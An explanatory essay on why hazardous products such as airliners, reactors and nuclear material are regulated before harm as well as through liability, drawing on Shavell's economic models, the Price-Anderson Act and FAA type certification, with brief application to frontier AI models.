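# Why dangerous products are regulated by design, inputs and process as well as by outcome: aviation, nuclear materials and frontier AI

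## The points at which a dangerous product can be regulated

Governments use product safety regulation to keep aircraft, reactors, medicines and other hazardous goods from hurting people. Some of it is control in advance, meaning legal requirements such as licences, approvals and inspections that apply before any harm has happened. The main alternative is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm afterwards. Governments usually use both. The practical dispute is over which stages, from the raw materials to the accident, are worth regulating given the burden each rule imposes.

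That dispute now extends to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws that single them out often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a regulator can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. Some capable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters, and nobody can recall the copies.

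### The chain from inputs to harm

Before a product can hurt anyone, somebody has to obtain the inputs, design it, manufacture it, operate it and put it to some use. A rule can apply at any of these steps. Input control restricts the materials, equipment or other resources that a dangerous product needs. Design approval is official permission for a design that the maker has shown to meet set requirements. Process supervision is continuing oversight of how an organisation builds, maintains or runs a product. A use rule governs what people may do with the product, whatever its design. Liability applies after the product has caused harm. A government can also try to prevent the product from being made at all. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* summarises the injury researcher William Haddon's list of prevention strategies, which includes not making gunpowder.

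Governments barely regulate the inputs to an airliner, because aluminium, carbon fibre and jet fuel are ordinary goods with many other buyers. Substantial control begins with the design, which the aviation authority approves by issuing a type certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required US officials to find that the design met the airworthiness rules, or that other aspects of it provided equivalent safety where it fell short, and that no feature made the aircraft unsafe for its category. The eCFR's *Title 14*, the continually updated online edition of US aviation law, has separate sections on the type design, inspection and tests, flight tests and the maintenance instructions that must come with the aircraft. The authority then supervises the factory, the airline, the mechanics and the pilots. Rules on use cover matters such as where the aircraft may fly and what cargo it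 may carry. If the aircraft crashes, passengers' families can sue.

A nuclear weapon has the same links, but governments put most of their effort into controlling its essential input, which is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. They focus there because neither material occurs naturally in usable form, and making either takes conspicuous industrial plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards are based on the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. Governments control weapon design mostly through secrecy rather than certification. A treaty forbids most states to manufacture the weapon. In the few states that have it, military custody and the law of war cover operation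 and use. Liability contributes almost nothing, because no court could collect enough damages to cover the destruction of a city.

Nuclear weapons and airliners seem to be regulated at different points because their production has different bottlenecks. Building a bomb requires a small number of unusual materials and machines. Everything needed to build an airliner is available on the open market, but a manufacturer builds hundreds of aircraft to a single design, so one careful review of that design protects passengers on all of them.

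### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

The chain shows where a rule can act. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), sorted legal controls into three groups by when they act.

The state can intervene before an act by preventing it. Shavell's examples include fencing a reservoir so nobody can pollute it, denying a nuclear power plant permission to operate, and using force to stop a person from shooting someone.

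The state can punish an act after it occurs, whether or not it has caused harm. It can prosecute a person who shoots at somebody and misses, or fine a hotel that lacks the required sprinklers even if no fire has broken out. The prospect of a fine gives the owner a reason to install sprinklers, but it does not physically stop the hotel from opening without them.

After harm occurs, the state or the victim can hold the responsible party liable. Tort law works this way, by letting injured people sue for damages. Criminal law also depends partly on outcomes, since murder carries a heavier sentence than attempted murder.

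Safety regulation works at the two earlier points, by preventing an act or by penalizing it. For example, a restaurant may be barred from opening until it passes an inspection, or fined for badly marked exits. Shavell also distinguishes legal rules by who initiates enforcement. Victims bring tort suits, while public officials enforce safety rules, largely because ordinary people cannot judge the design of a nuclear plant and would not be allowed into a drug factory to inspect it.

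Shavell concedes that the scheme assumes a single act. Real conduct is a sequence of acts, and he notes that punishing someone for brandishing a gun may also prevent the shooting. Product regulation has the same complication. A fine for selling uranium without a licence comes after the sale but well before anyone could assemble a weapon. Whether a rule counts as early or late therefore depends on which step it is measured against, and arguments about "acting before harm" can go wrong when the two sides have different steps in mind.

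### Design rules, performance standards and management-based rules

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into three stages, planning, acting and output, and matches a kind of rule to each. Two rules that apply at the same stage can still require very different things.

Technology-based rules, called design rules when they apply to a product, act on what the firm does. They specify equipment, steps or features, such as a particular valve or grade of steel. Performance standards act on output. They set a required result, such as a cap on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based rules act on planning. The firm must study its own hazards, write procedures to control them and, usually, follow those procedures.

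Food safety shows why a regulator might want management-based regulation. US inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to review their own processes stage by stage and identify the critical control points, where a hazard can be removed or reduced. For each point, the plant sets a limit, monitors it, plans what to do when a reading exceeds it, and keeps records that inspectors can read. The plant chooses its own limits and doesn't need its plan approved in advance, though inspectors can later find the plan inadequate.

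Chemical plants came under similar duties in the 1990s, after the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people. Some of these duties are much stricter than others. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing that use, but did not require them to carry the plans out. Stricter rules require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator may have to accept the safety case before work starts.

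Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among the three should depend on how much it costs the government to measure the result it wants, and on how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time.

- Where measurement is cheap, a performance standard is workable, and firms can look for the least costly way to meet it.
- Where firms are alike and their technology is stable, a design rule is workable, because one good solution will suit nearly all of them.
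- Where results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly, the case for management-based rules is strongest. Even then the benefit is only potential, since a firm can write a fine plan and do little about it.

This scheme is theoretical, and the evidence for it is limited. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, reported that an expert committee found little systematic evidence on the advantages of one regulatory design over another. The committee compared pipeline and offshore oil regulation in North America and around the North Sea, and found that regulators used every type of regulation at once, including detailed prescriptions.

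### Two meanings of "outcome"

Regulating outcomes can mean either of two policies. One is to make somebody pay after harm occurs. The other is to require a measurable level of performance, perhaps years before anyone could get hurt. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* distinguishes them by how close the required result is to the problem that worries the regulator. A cap on sulphur dioxide emissions, or a demonstration that everyone can leave a building within a set time, concerns one step on the way to harm. Liability for an oil spill concerns the harm itself. Common usage blurs this distinction, and the National Academies found "performance-based" applied both to measured limits and to management duties that set no limit.

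The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's systems in advance, partly against a performance target. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less, and no single failure may cause one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to log a billion hours, which is too long to wait for flight records to show whether a design meets the target. The manufacturer therefore has to predict the result from analysis and tests, and the FAA has to judge the prediction.

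An airliner's approval therefore combines control in advance, design approval and a performance standard. It also relies on process supervision, because the FAA wants convincing evidence that the failure will not occur when people build, fly and maintain the aircraft according to approved procedures. Evacuations happen for so many reasons that the FAA could not define scenarios in which to calculate a probability for slides and emergency lighting, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment instead.

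*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists several ways in which performance standards differ, including how specific the required result is, how close it is to the regulator's real goal, and how the regulator determines performance. Performance can mean a measured emission or a calculated failure rate, but the calculated rate is only as good as its assumptions.

The line between performance rules and design rules is also blurred. In a 1988 case that the Mercatus Center discusses, a US court observed that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes the US Office of Management and Budget, which considers it misleading to speak of a performance standard when there is "only one feasible way to meet it". Regulators can also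 use inputs to work out results. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into it, without a detector on the chimney.

### How usual is control in advance?

The table below shows how eight dangerous products are regulated, mainly under US law, to test whether governments usually control such products before they do harm.

| Product | Check before sale or first use | Left to liability |
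|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Regulator approves the design, the factory and each finished aircraft | Crashes from defects, bad maintenance or crew error |
| Nuclear reactor | Regulator licenses construction and operation | Harm to the public, up to a legal cap |
| Nuclear material | Holder needs a licence; in most countries international inspectors check the accounts | Leaks and exposures; in practice, not a bomb |
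| Medicine | Regulator reviews trial evidence and labelling, and inspects factories | Contaminated batches, inadequate warnings |
| Explosives | Makers, dealers and buyers need a licence or permit | Blasting damage, often without proof of carelessness |
| Car | Maker certifies that it meets federal standards; Europe requires official approval | Defects and many crash injuries |
| Toy | Laboratory tests samples and the maker certifies the toy; no official approval | Injuries from defects |
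| Kitchen knife | No approval | Defects, such as a blade that snaps; criminal law deals with stabbings |

The eight examples broadly support "usually", with some qualifications. Five need an official's permission, though for explosives and nuclear material the permission goes mainly to the person who holds them. Cars and toys must meet standards in advance, but in the United States no official has to approve the model before it goes on sale. The knife faces neither requirement. Eight hand-picked products cannot show how often dangerous products need permission, and the selection leans towards things that people already think of as dangerous, partly because governments regulate them.

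For most of the products at the top of the table, either a single failure can hurt a great many people or the person at risk cannot see the danger. A buyer cannot tell, for example, whether a tablet will damage the liver. The number of deaths does not explain the pattern, because in most years kitchen knives, which buyers can see are sharp, kill more people in Britain than airliners do.

Liability appears in every row, though it does little in some of them. Shavell uses the example of fire to explain why regulation and liability overlap. An inspector can easily check that a restaurant has sprinklers, and the requirement catches owners who are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm they might cause and so under-deterred by the prospect of a lawsuit. Inspectors can't monitor every oily rag in a storage closet, but the threat of a suit still gives an owner with assets a reason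 to take care. This is why compliance with a safety regulation is not a general defence in tort. An owner who installed every required sprinkler can still have to pay for a fire that the rags started.

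## Deciding whether penalties after harm would be enough

Liability leaves safety decisions to the people who usually know most about the risk. Someone cutting down a tree in a back garden can see which way it leans and how close the neighbour's garage is. An official would have to visit to learn as much, and visiting every garden would be impractical. If the owner has to pay for damage to the garage, they have a reason to use that knowledge without the government writing a rule about cutting down trees.

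Courts can also decide liability with fairly little information. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes two main rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, careless or not, so a court needs to establish only the harm and its cause. Under negligence, the more common rule, the injurer pays only if they took less care than the court thinks reasonable, so the court must also decide what care was reasonable.

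The other advantage of liability is that courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas inspectors have to visit every operator, including the many who would never have had an accident. If the threat of damages made everyone careful enough to prevent all accidents, the liability system would cost nothing to run. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other administrative costs average a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply, so the main justification for liability has to be the accidents it prevents.

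### Four things to find out about a risk

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide whether liability or regulation will do better.

- Who knows more about the risk. For everyday accidents it is nearly always the parties themselves. For a drug's side effects or a suspected carcinogen, a regulator with medical staff may know more than the firm.
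- Whether the party could pay. A hotel fire or a burst dam can easily cost more than the owner has.
- Whether anyone would sue. A person's lung cancer might come from a workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither. Some harm takes decades to appear, and some is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile.
- What each system costs to administer.

Knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability, while inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit favour regulation. Shavell thought that practice roughly follows this pattern, with liability dominating for accidents such as one person bumping into another or a tree being dropped on a garage, and regulation dominating in health and environmental protection. He did not claim that legislators reason this way, and he acknowledged that interest groups also shape the result.

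Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that firms as well as individuals can lack the assets and insurance to pay a court's award. Even a rich company can be judgment-proof in this sense if its product could do enough damage. Such a company takes too little care, and it also has too much reason to be in the business, because other people bear part of the losses it causes.

When injurers sometimes escape liability, the standard remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that an injurer has to pay. If victims succeed in only half of cases, for example, a court can double the damages it awards so that the injurer's expected payment equals the harm. This works only if the injurer can afford the larger award. Someone who has $60,000 and causes $50,000 of harm could pay ordinary damages in full, but not the doubled award of $100,000.

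### The model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the first three considerations into a short piece of algebra. A party spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm worth h. The total expected cost to society is therefore

x + p(x)h.

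Care is at its best level when another dollar spent on it would prevent exactly a dollar of expected harm. Parties who could do more harm should spend more.

A party who faces only liability solves a different problem. Victims sue with probability q, and the party has assets of y, so it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If suit is certain and the assets cover the harm, this is the same as society's problem and liability alone gives the ideal result. Otherwise the party behaves as though the harm were only q · min(h, y), and takes too little care. Its care still rises with the harm it could do, but only until the harm reaches the value of its assets. Beyond that point, further harm makes no difference to it.

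In Shavell's model, a regulator can compel care whatever a party's assets, but it knows only how harm varies across parties, not how much harm a particular party is likely to cause. It must therefore set one standard for everyone, and the best one is the level of care that suits a party of average risk. As a result, safer parties spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little.

The better policy depends on the size of the two errors. Regulation is better if q or y is low enough, or if the parties are similar enough that a single standard fits most of them, and liability is better otherwise.

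### A worked example

In Shavell's numerical example, a party that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each additional $10 of care cuts the probability by about 63%. If an accident would cause h dollars of harm, the ideal spending on care is 10 · ln(0.1h) dollars. Harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000, so the ideal ranges from about $69 for the safest party to about $92 for the most dangerous. A regulator who has to set one figure for all parties should choose $86.12, the ideal for the average harm of $55,000.

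Suppose every party has $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued after an accident. The most dangerous party acts as if $72,000 (90% of $80,000) were at stake and spends about $89 on precautions, which is close to the ideal. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the same party acts as if only $30,000 were at stake and spends about $80. Its probability of an accident is then one in 3,000, compared with one in 10,000 at the ideal level of spending.

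The table gives the average cost per party, counting care and expected harm. Shavell published the standards and rankings, and the dollar totals follow from his formula. If every party took its own ideal care, the average would be $94.66.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Uniform standard alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.77 | $96.12 | $94.77, with a standard of $70 |
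| $70,000 and 65% | $96.21 | $96.12 | $96.07, with a standard of $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.46 | $96.12 | $96.12, with a standard of $86.12 |

Liability clearly does better in the top row and regulation in the bottom row. Shavell also counted the middle case in favor of liability, but it is better read as a tie, because the formula puts the two within ten cents of each other, with regulation very slightly ahead.

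The last column shows why a government would often want both a standard and liability. In the middle case, any party that could do more than about $31,000 of harm already spends over $76 because it fears a lawsuit. Since liability governs what these parties spend, the standard affects only the safer ones, and the regulator can set it to suit them instead of making them spend $86. This is consistent with the rule that complying with regulation is no general defence in tort. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to make anyone spend more than $86.12, so adding it to the standard has no effect.

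Combining regulation with liability gains little here, about 14 cents per party in the middle row compared with liability alone. That may just reflect the numbers Shavell picked, but it suggests that the case for using both is weaker than it sounds unless each policy covers a serious gap in the other.

Shavell then assumed that part of the harm depends on a common factor, such as how toxic a substance is, that only the regulator can measure. This factor adds $0, $10,000 or $20,000 to everyone's harm, and the parties know only that the three amounts are equally likely. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard to combine with liability is zero if the true figure is $0, $70 if it is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. A regulator with better science should therefore step in when the danger is greater than firms believe, and can rely on liability when it is smaller.

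The algebra omits administrative costs, which could change the ranking. Shavell roughly estimated legal and other costs at $200 per accident, with about three accidents for every 10,000 parties, so liability would cost about six cents per party to administer. Checking that each party complies with a standard would surely cost more, although random inspections would reduce the cost. In the bottom row of the table, regulation beats liability by $3.34 per party, so an inspection costing $5 per party would more than cancel that advantage.

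### Harm far beyond what anyone could pay

The example stops at harm of $100,000 and assets of $60,000, but the gap is much wider for the technologies that governments worry about most. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets could do $100 million of harm and would certainly be sued. With the same formula for accidents, it ought to spend about $161 on care but will spend about $115. The probability of an accident rises from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, and the expected harm from $10 to $1,000. The firm saves $46 by imposing an extra $990 of expected loss on other people.

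In Shavell's model, raising the damages doesn't help, because the firm can already lose everything it has. Penalties can also fail to encourage the many precautions that limit the damage once something has gone wrong. A firm with $1 million gains nothing by paying for equipment that would reduce a $100 million accident to a $5 million one, since either would bankrupt it. Shavell's model doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes that care changes only the chance of an accident, not its size.

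A government could respond by requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that both can improve incentives but have drawbacks. A minimum asset requirement can shut out small firms whose activity would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when the insurer can observe how careful the customer is, because it can then charge careless customers more. When it cannot, the cover weakens the customer's reason to take care. An insurer that inspects and sets conditions is doing much of a regulator's job, but only for risks it can price and is willing to cover.

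Irreversible harm takes the argument further from Shavell, who expressed every harm as a sum of money, h, that the injurer could in principle pay. Irreversibility does not by itself defeat deterrence, since a firm that expects to pay heavily for a death still has reason to prevent it. But it does remove the chance to correct a mistake. If liability is too weak to prevent warehouse fires, legislators can see this after the first few and tighten the rules before most warehouses have burned. If an accident makes a region uninhabitable, tighter rules come too late for the people who lived there. In the extreme case, there might be no working court and nobody left to bring a claim.

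Regulators also make mistakes, and wrongly refusing a permit harms people, such as patients who go without a medicine. But a government can usually reverse a refusal later. The case for acting in advance therefore becomes stronger as harm becomes harder to undo, even where the regulator knows less than the firm. Shavell's model can't determine how much stronger, so that remains a matter of judgement.

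Shavell's model also leaves out deliberate attackers. The parties in it would all prefer that no accident happened but dislike paying to prevent one, whereas an attacker wants the harm. If the attack is worth B to the attacker, damages deter it only when the expected payment, q · min(h, y), is greater than B, and a person who expects to die or disappear treats q as roughly zero. Prison deters some people who have no money to lose, which is one reason Shavell lists criminal liability among the responses to the judgment-proof problem, but it does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to stand trial.

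Damages might still influence the firms that supply an attacker. A seller of explosives has assets, can be found and does not want its products used in an attack. If courts would hold the seller responsible for a customer's crime, the seller has a reason to check who is buying, and all four of Shavell's considerations apply to the seller instead of the attacker. Proposals to make AI developers liable for misuse of their models rest on the same reasoning. This approach works only if courts are willing to trace the harm back through someone else's deliberate act and the supplier can pay for it.

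### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

A nuclear power accident could cause more harm than the operator could pay for. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when it was widely accepted that utilities and reactor suppliers would not enter the business without a limit on their liability. The Act caps liability and requires two layers of insurance.

In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations required the owner of a large power reactor to have $500 million of primary cover, shared by all the reactors at a site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the United States contribute to a pool. For each reactor, they pay up to $158,026,000 in total and no more than $24,714,000 in any one year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counted 95 reactors in the pool in July 2025, made up of the 94 in operation and one unit at San Onofre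 that was still taking part (*Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) still listed 94 licensed reactors in August 2026, so the pool appears not to have changed.

Together the two layers provide about $15.5 billion for a single accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates that a 5% surcharge on the industry's contributions can raise this to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would then decide whether to pay the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify a source of funds. Because of the annual limit, owners could take more than six years to pay their contributions in full.

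The Act deals well with some of the problems Shavell describes. Reactor owners must accept all liability for damage to the public and, after a severe release, waive most of their legal defences, so victims have a good chance of being paid. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last litigation ended in 2003.

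Sharing the cost among reactor owners, however, weakens the link between one operator's carelessness and what that operator pays. Once damage passes $500 million, the owner of the reactor that failed pays the same contribution per reactor as every other owner, at most about $166 million with the surcharge, or roughly 1% of the second layer. The owner also stands to lose the plant, which may be the stronger reason for care. Sharing the cost does give each owner an interest in how the other reactors are run.

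No US accident has exhausted even the first layer, so it is unclear whether the cap is high enough. The Congressional Research Service compares it with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation. Media reports put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The cap for a similar accident at three reactors on one US site would be $47.8 billion, a little over half that figure. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed fund, while ordinary lawsuits might provide that money more slowly or not at all.

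Both can be right, because the Act seems to work better at compensating people than at making reactors safe. Congress has never relied on it for safety. Every reactor in the pool also needs an NRC licence, so the good safety record of American reactors can't show what liability alone would have achieved.

### What happened when small-aircraft makers lost some of their liability

A 1994 change in American law gave economists a rare chance to measure the effect of removing liability. Makers of small aircraft had been facing lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. Cessna and Beech had stopped producing small aircraft, and Piper had gone bankrupt. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most product-liability claims against the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once an aircraft was 18 years old.

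In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used that cut-off to study accidents. From registration and accident records for more than 210,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, they sampled 10,000 aircraft that had been in an accident and 10,000 that had not, and weighted the two groups to match the whole fleet. They compared the change in accident risk after 1994 for aircraft over 18 years old with the change for younger aircraft, adjusting for age, model, year of manufacture and approved uses.

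Accidents fell once manufacturers no longer had to pay, contrary to what one might expect. In Helland and Tabarrok's preferred estimate, the annual probability of an accident dropped by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. A second test, which used only the years after 1994 and looked at aircraft as they turned 18, gave almost the same figure. The effect disappeared when they treated the law as if it had passed in 1987, which makes it less likely that something else about 18-year-old aircraft was responsible. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft suggested a fall of about 15%, but that result was not statistically significant. Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives the figure in the published version as 13.6%.

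This happened because owners and pilots, who could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, had more reason to look after themselves. They retired old aircraft sooner, flew much less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The evidence that they flew fewer hours overall was weak, partly because the data on hours were coarse. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because somebody else will bear the loss. Simply dividing the loss between maker and owner cannot give both a full incentive to be careful, because each bears only part of it.

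The study does not show that liability makes aircraft more dangerous in general. The manufacturers had designed and built these aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means the study did not test whether the threat of lawsuits leads makers to design safer aircraft in the first place. Owners of small aircraft also have an unusual amount of control over their own safety, whereas airline passengers who lost the right to sue could not make their flights safer by taking more care.

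Some evidence suggests that liability also made flying less safe by raising the price of new aircraft. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying older planes, and the paper estimates that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% over the period from 1981 to 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built aircraft, which crash more often. These estimates depend on attributing the collapse in sales to liability, and a fall that large may have had other causes. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that heavier penalties do not always improve safety.

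### When courts make mistakes

Shavell argues for regulation because liability is often too weak. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that liability can also be too unpredictable. They point out that governments regulate many large, well-insured corporations, which the judgment-proof problem does not explain very well. Their explanation is that courts make mistakes, and firms with good products stay out of the market because they fear being wrongly blamed.

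One example is a company deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. Some designs are relatively safe and gain nothing from extra precautions, while others are relatively unsafe and need them. After an accident, a court can tell whether the company took the precautions but may misjudge whether the design needed them. A company with a safe design therefore risks paying damages for omitting precautions that would not have helped. If the plant would bring benefits the company can't charge for, such as cleaner air, the company may decide not to build it even though the country would be better off with it.

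A regulator can reduce this risk by examining the design beforehand. If it finds the design safe, the law can promise the company lower damages after an accident, or none. Regulation then increases the amount of activity, contrary to the usual expectation. Although the regulator may also make mistakes, the scheme can still help as long as its findings carry some information and the promise goes mostly to companies whose designs are safe.

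Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for regulation assumes that society gains more from the activity than the firm does, before counting accidents, and that the government cannot subsidize the firm. Without the first assumption, their reason for regulating disappears. They also set aside the judgment-proof problem, so their model does not cover a firm that could do a hundred times more harm than it could pay for.

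Schwartzstein and Shleifer's conclusion is also in tension with the legal rule that compliance is no defence. Shavell would keep liability alongside regulation because it encourages firms to do more than the minimum. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would sometimes give that up to stop lawsuits from discouraging useful products. The US Supreme Court has decided that approval by the Food and Drug Administration protects the makers of medical devices from certain claims, but does not protect drug makers in the same way. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think that full protection might make sense for vaccines and other medicines, where the wider benefits can be very large, but not for aircraft. Where a regulator might mistakenly approve an unsafe design that would do more harm than good, they would reduce damages without removing them, so that some companies with unsafe designs still decide not to build.

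## Approving an aircraft design before it carries passengers

A regulator's examination of a product justifies lowering the company's liability only if the examination is good. Few products are examined for longer than an airliner, and the FAA's review of a new type commonly takes five years or more. The manufacturer does most of the work. It designs, analyses and tests the aircraft, then has to persuade the FAA that it meets the rules.

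### From application to type certificate

Under the eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the application itself contains only a form, a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and whatever basic data the company has. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), a manual for the agency's own staff, encourages companies to brief officials on unusual features before applying. The company must also submit a certification plan, and officials should reject the application if the plan suggests that the company does not understand how much work is involved.

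The application date normally fixes the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. A manufacturer could hardly finish an airliner if the requirements kept changing, but a regulator doesn't want a new aircraft to meet only very old ones. An application for an airliner therefore lasts five years, unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the start. A company that applied in 2020 under the five-year limit and expected its certificate in 2028 would have to meet the rules in force in 2023 or later.

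A company that changes an existing design can usually amend the old certificate. It needs a new one only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again. This avoids much repeated work, and it means that parts of a new model may be approved under old rules.

When a design has features that the rules were not written for, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements meant to make that product as safe as the ordinary rules would. It did this for the lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. In January 2013 one of those batteries caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston, and nine days later another forced an emergency landing in Japan. Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, and the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. If the prediction had been right, the chance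 of two such failures so early would have been about one in 20,000. Nobody died, and the 787 returned to service with a redesigned battery installation. The case shows that when a technology is new, the regulator writing special conditions may have little more experience of it than the company does.

Once the company and the FAA know which rules apply, they agree on how the company will show that the design meets each one, which is called the means of compliance. The company can propose a ground test, a flight test, an analysis or a comparison with a design the FAA has already approved. The FAA decides which findings of compliance it will make itself and which it will leave to people it has authorised to act for it, some of whom work for the company.

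Testing follows a fixed order. Inspectors first check that the test aircraft matches the drawings, so that the results apply to the design being approved. The company's pilots fly it before the FAA's do, and the company must stop testing if its own pilot is unwilling to make a required test. The aircraft also goes through a period of ordinary flying to see whether everything works reliably. The eCFR sets this at 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine.

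Finally, the company gives the FAA its evidence and certifies in writing that it has complied with the requirements. If the FAA agrees, the company is legally entitled to the type certificate, so officials cannot refuse it because of general unease. The certificate normally has no expiry date, though the FAA can suspend or revoke it. It covers the design, and the FAA oversees factories and maintenance separately.

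### How severity sets the permitted probability

Many airworthiness rules concern one item, such as a door or a fuel tank, but Section 25.1309 applies to nearly all of an airliner's systems. Under this rule, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be. The company lists the ways in which each system could fail, judges how bad each failure would be for the aircraft and the people in it, and then shows that the failure is rare enough. The table gives the limits in the FAA's guidance and the number of failures each would allow in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year.

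| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour, roughly | Failures allowed in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 a year |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 1 every 3 years |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 1 every 333 years |

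Each limit applies to one failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Moving a failure up or down one severity category changes its permitted rate by a factor of 100, so the initial judgement of severity may be the most important step in the analysis.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British officials estimated that airliners had a severe accident about once in a million flight hours, and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident no more than once in 10 million hours. Checking that total against every possible hazard proved impractical, so the officials assumed, without counting them, that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. They gave each condition an equal share of the total, which came to one failure in a billion flight hours.

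The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. So besides calculating the probability of failure, companies have to assume that any one component will fail, however reliable it is, and make sure that the aircraft survives. If experience shows that a failure can happen, calculating its probability at below one in a billion is not enough to get the design approved.

### Why flying cannot prove the target

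Suppose an engineer wanted to show by flying alone that a particular catastrophic failure meets the limit. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, the engineer has to keep flying until that chance falls to 5%, which means

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

For a rate of one in a billion, T is about 3 billion hours without a failure. A single failure would raise that to about 4.7 billion. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 1,000 years to fly 3 billion hours. Even 25,000 airliners, close to the size of the world fleet, would need 40 years, and they would all have to be the same type.

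By the same formula, 300 hours of flying without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about one per 100 hours, an upper limit 10 million times the target.

Accident records are also slow to expose a bad design. A failure ten times as likely as the limit allows would have a 74% chance of not occurring in the fleet's first ten years. Regulators examine designs and analyses mainly because people would die before anyone could measure the failure rate.

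Engineers calculate such small probabilities by multiplying larger ones that they can measure. The FAA gives the example of a catastrophe that requires two faults, one of which can go unnoticed. If regular checks keep the chance that the hidden fault is present to one in 1,000, and the second fault occurs once in a million flight hours, the two coincide about once in a billion hours. A component already in use on many aircraft can build up enough hours to support a one-in-a-million estimate.

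This multiplication works only if the faults are independent. A bursting tyre can cut two hydraulic pipes that run side by side, and a mechanic can make the same mistake on both engines. The FAA therefore expects companies to look separately at equipment that shares a compartment, at outside events such as bird strikes, and at errors that could affect several parts at once. If a company overlooks such a link, its figure can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

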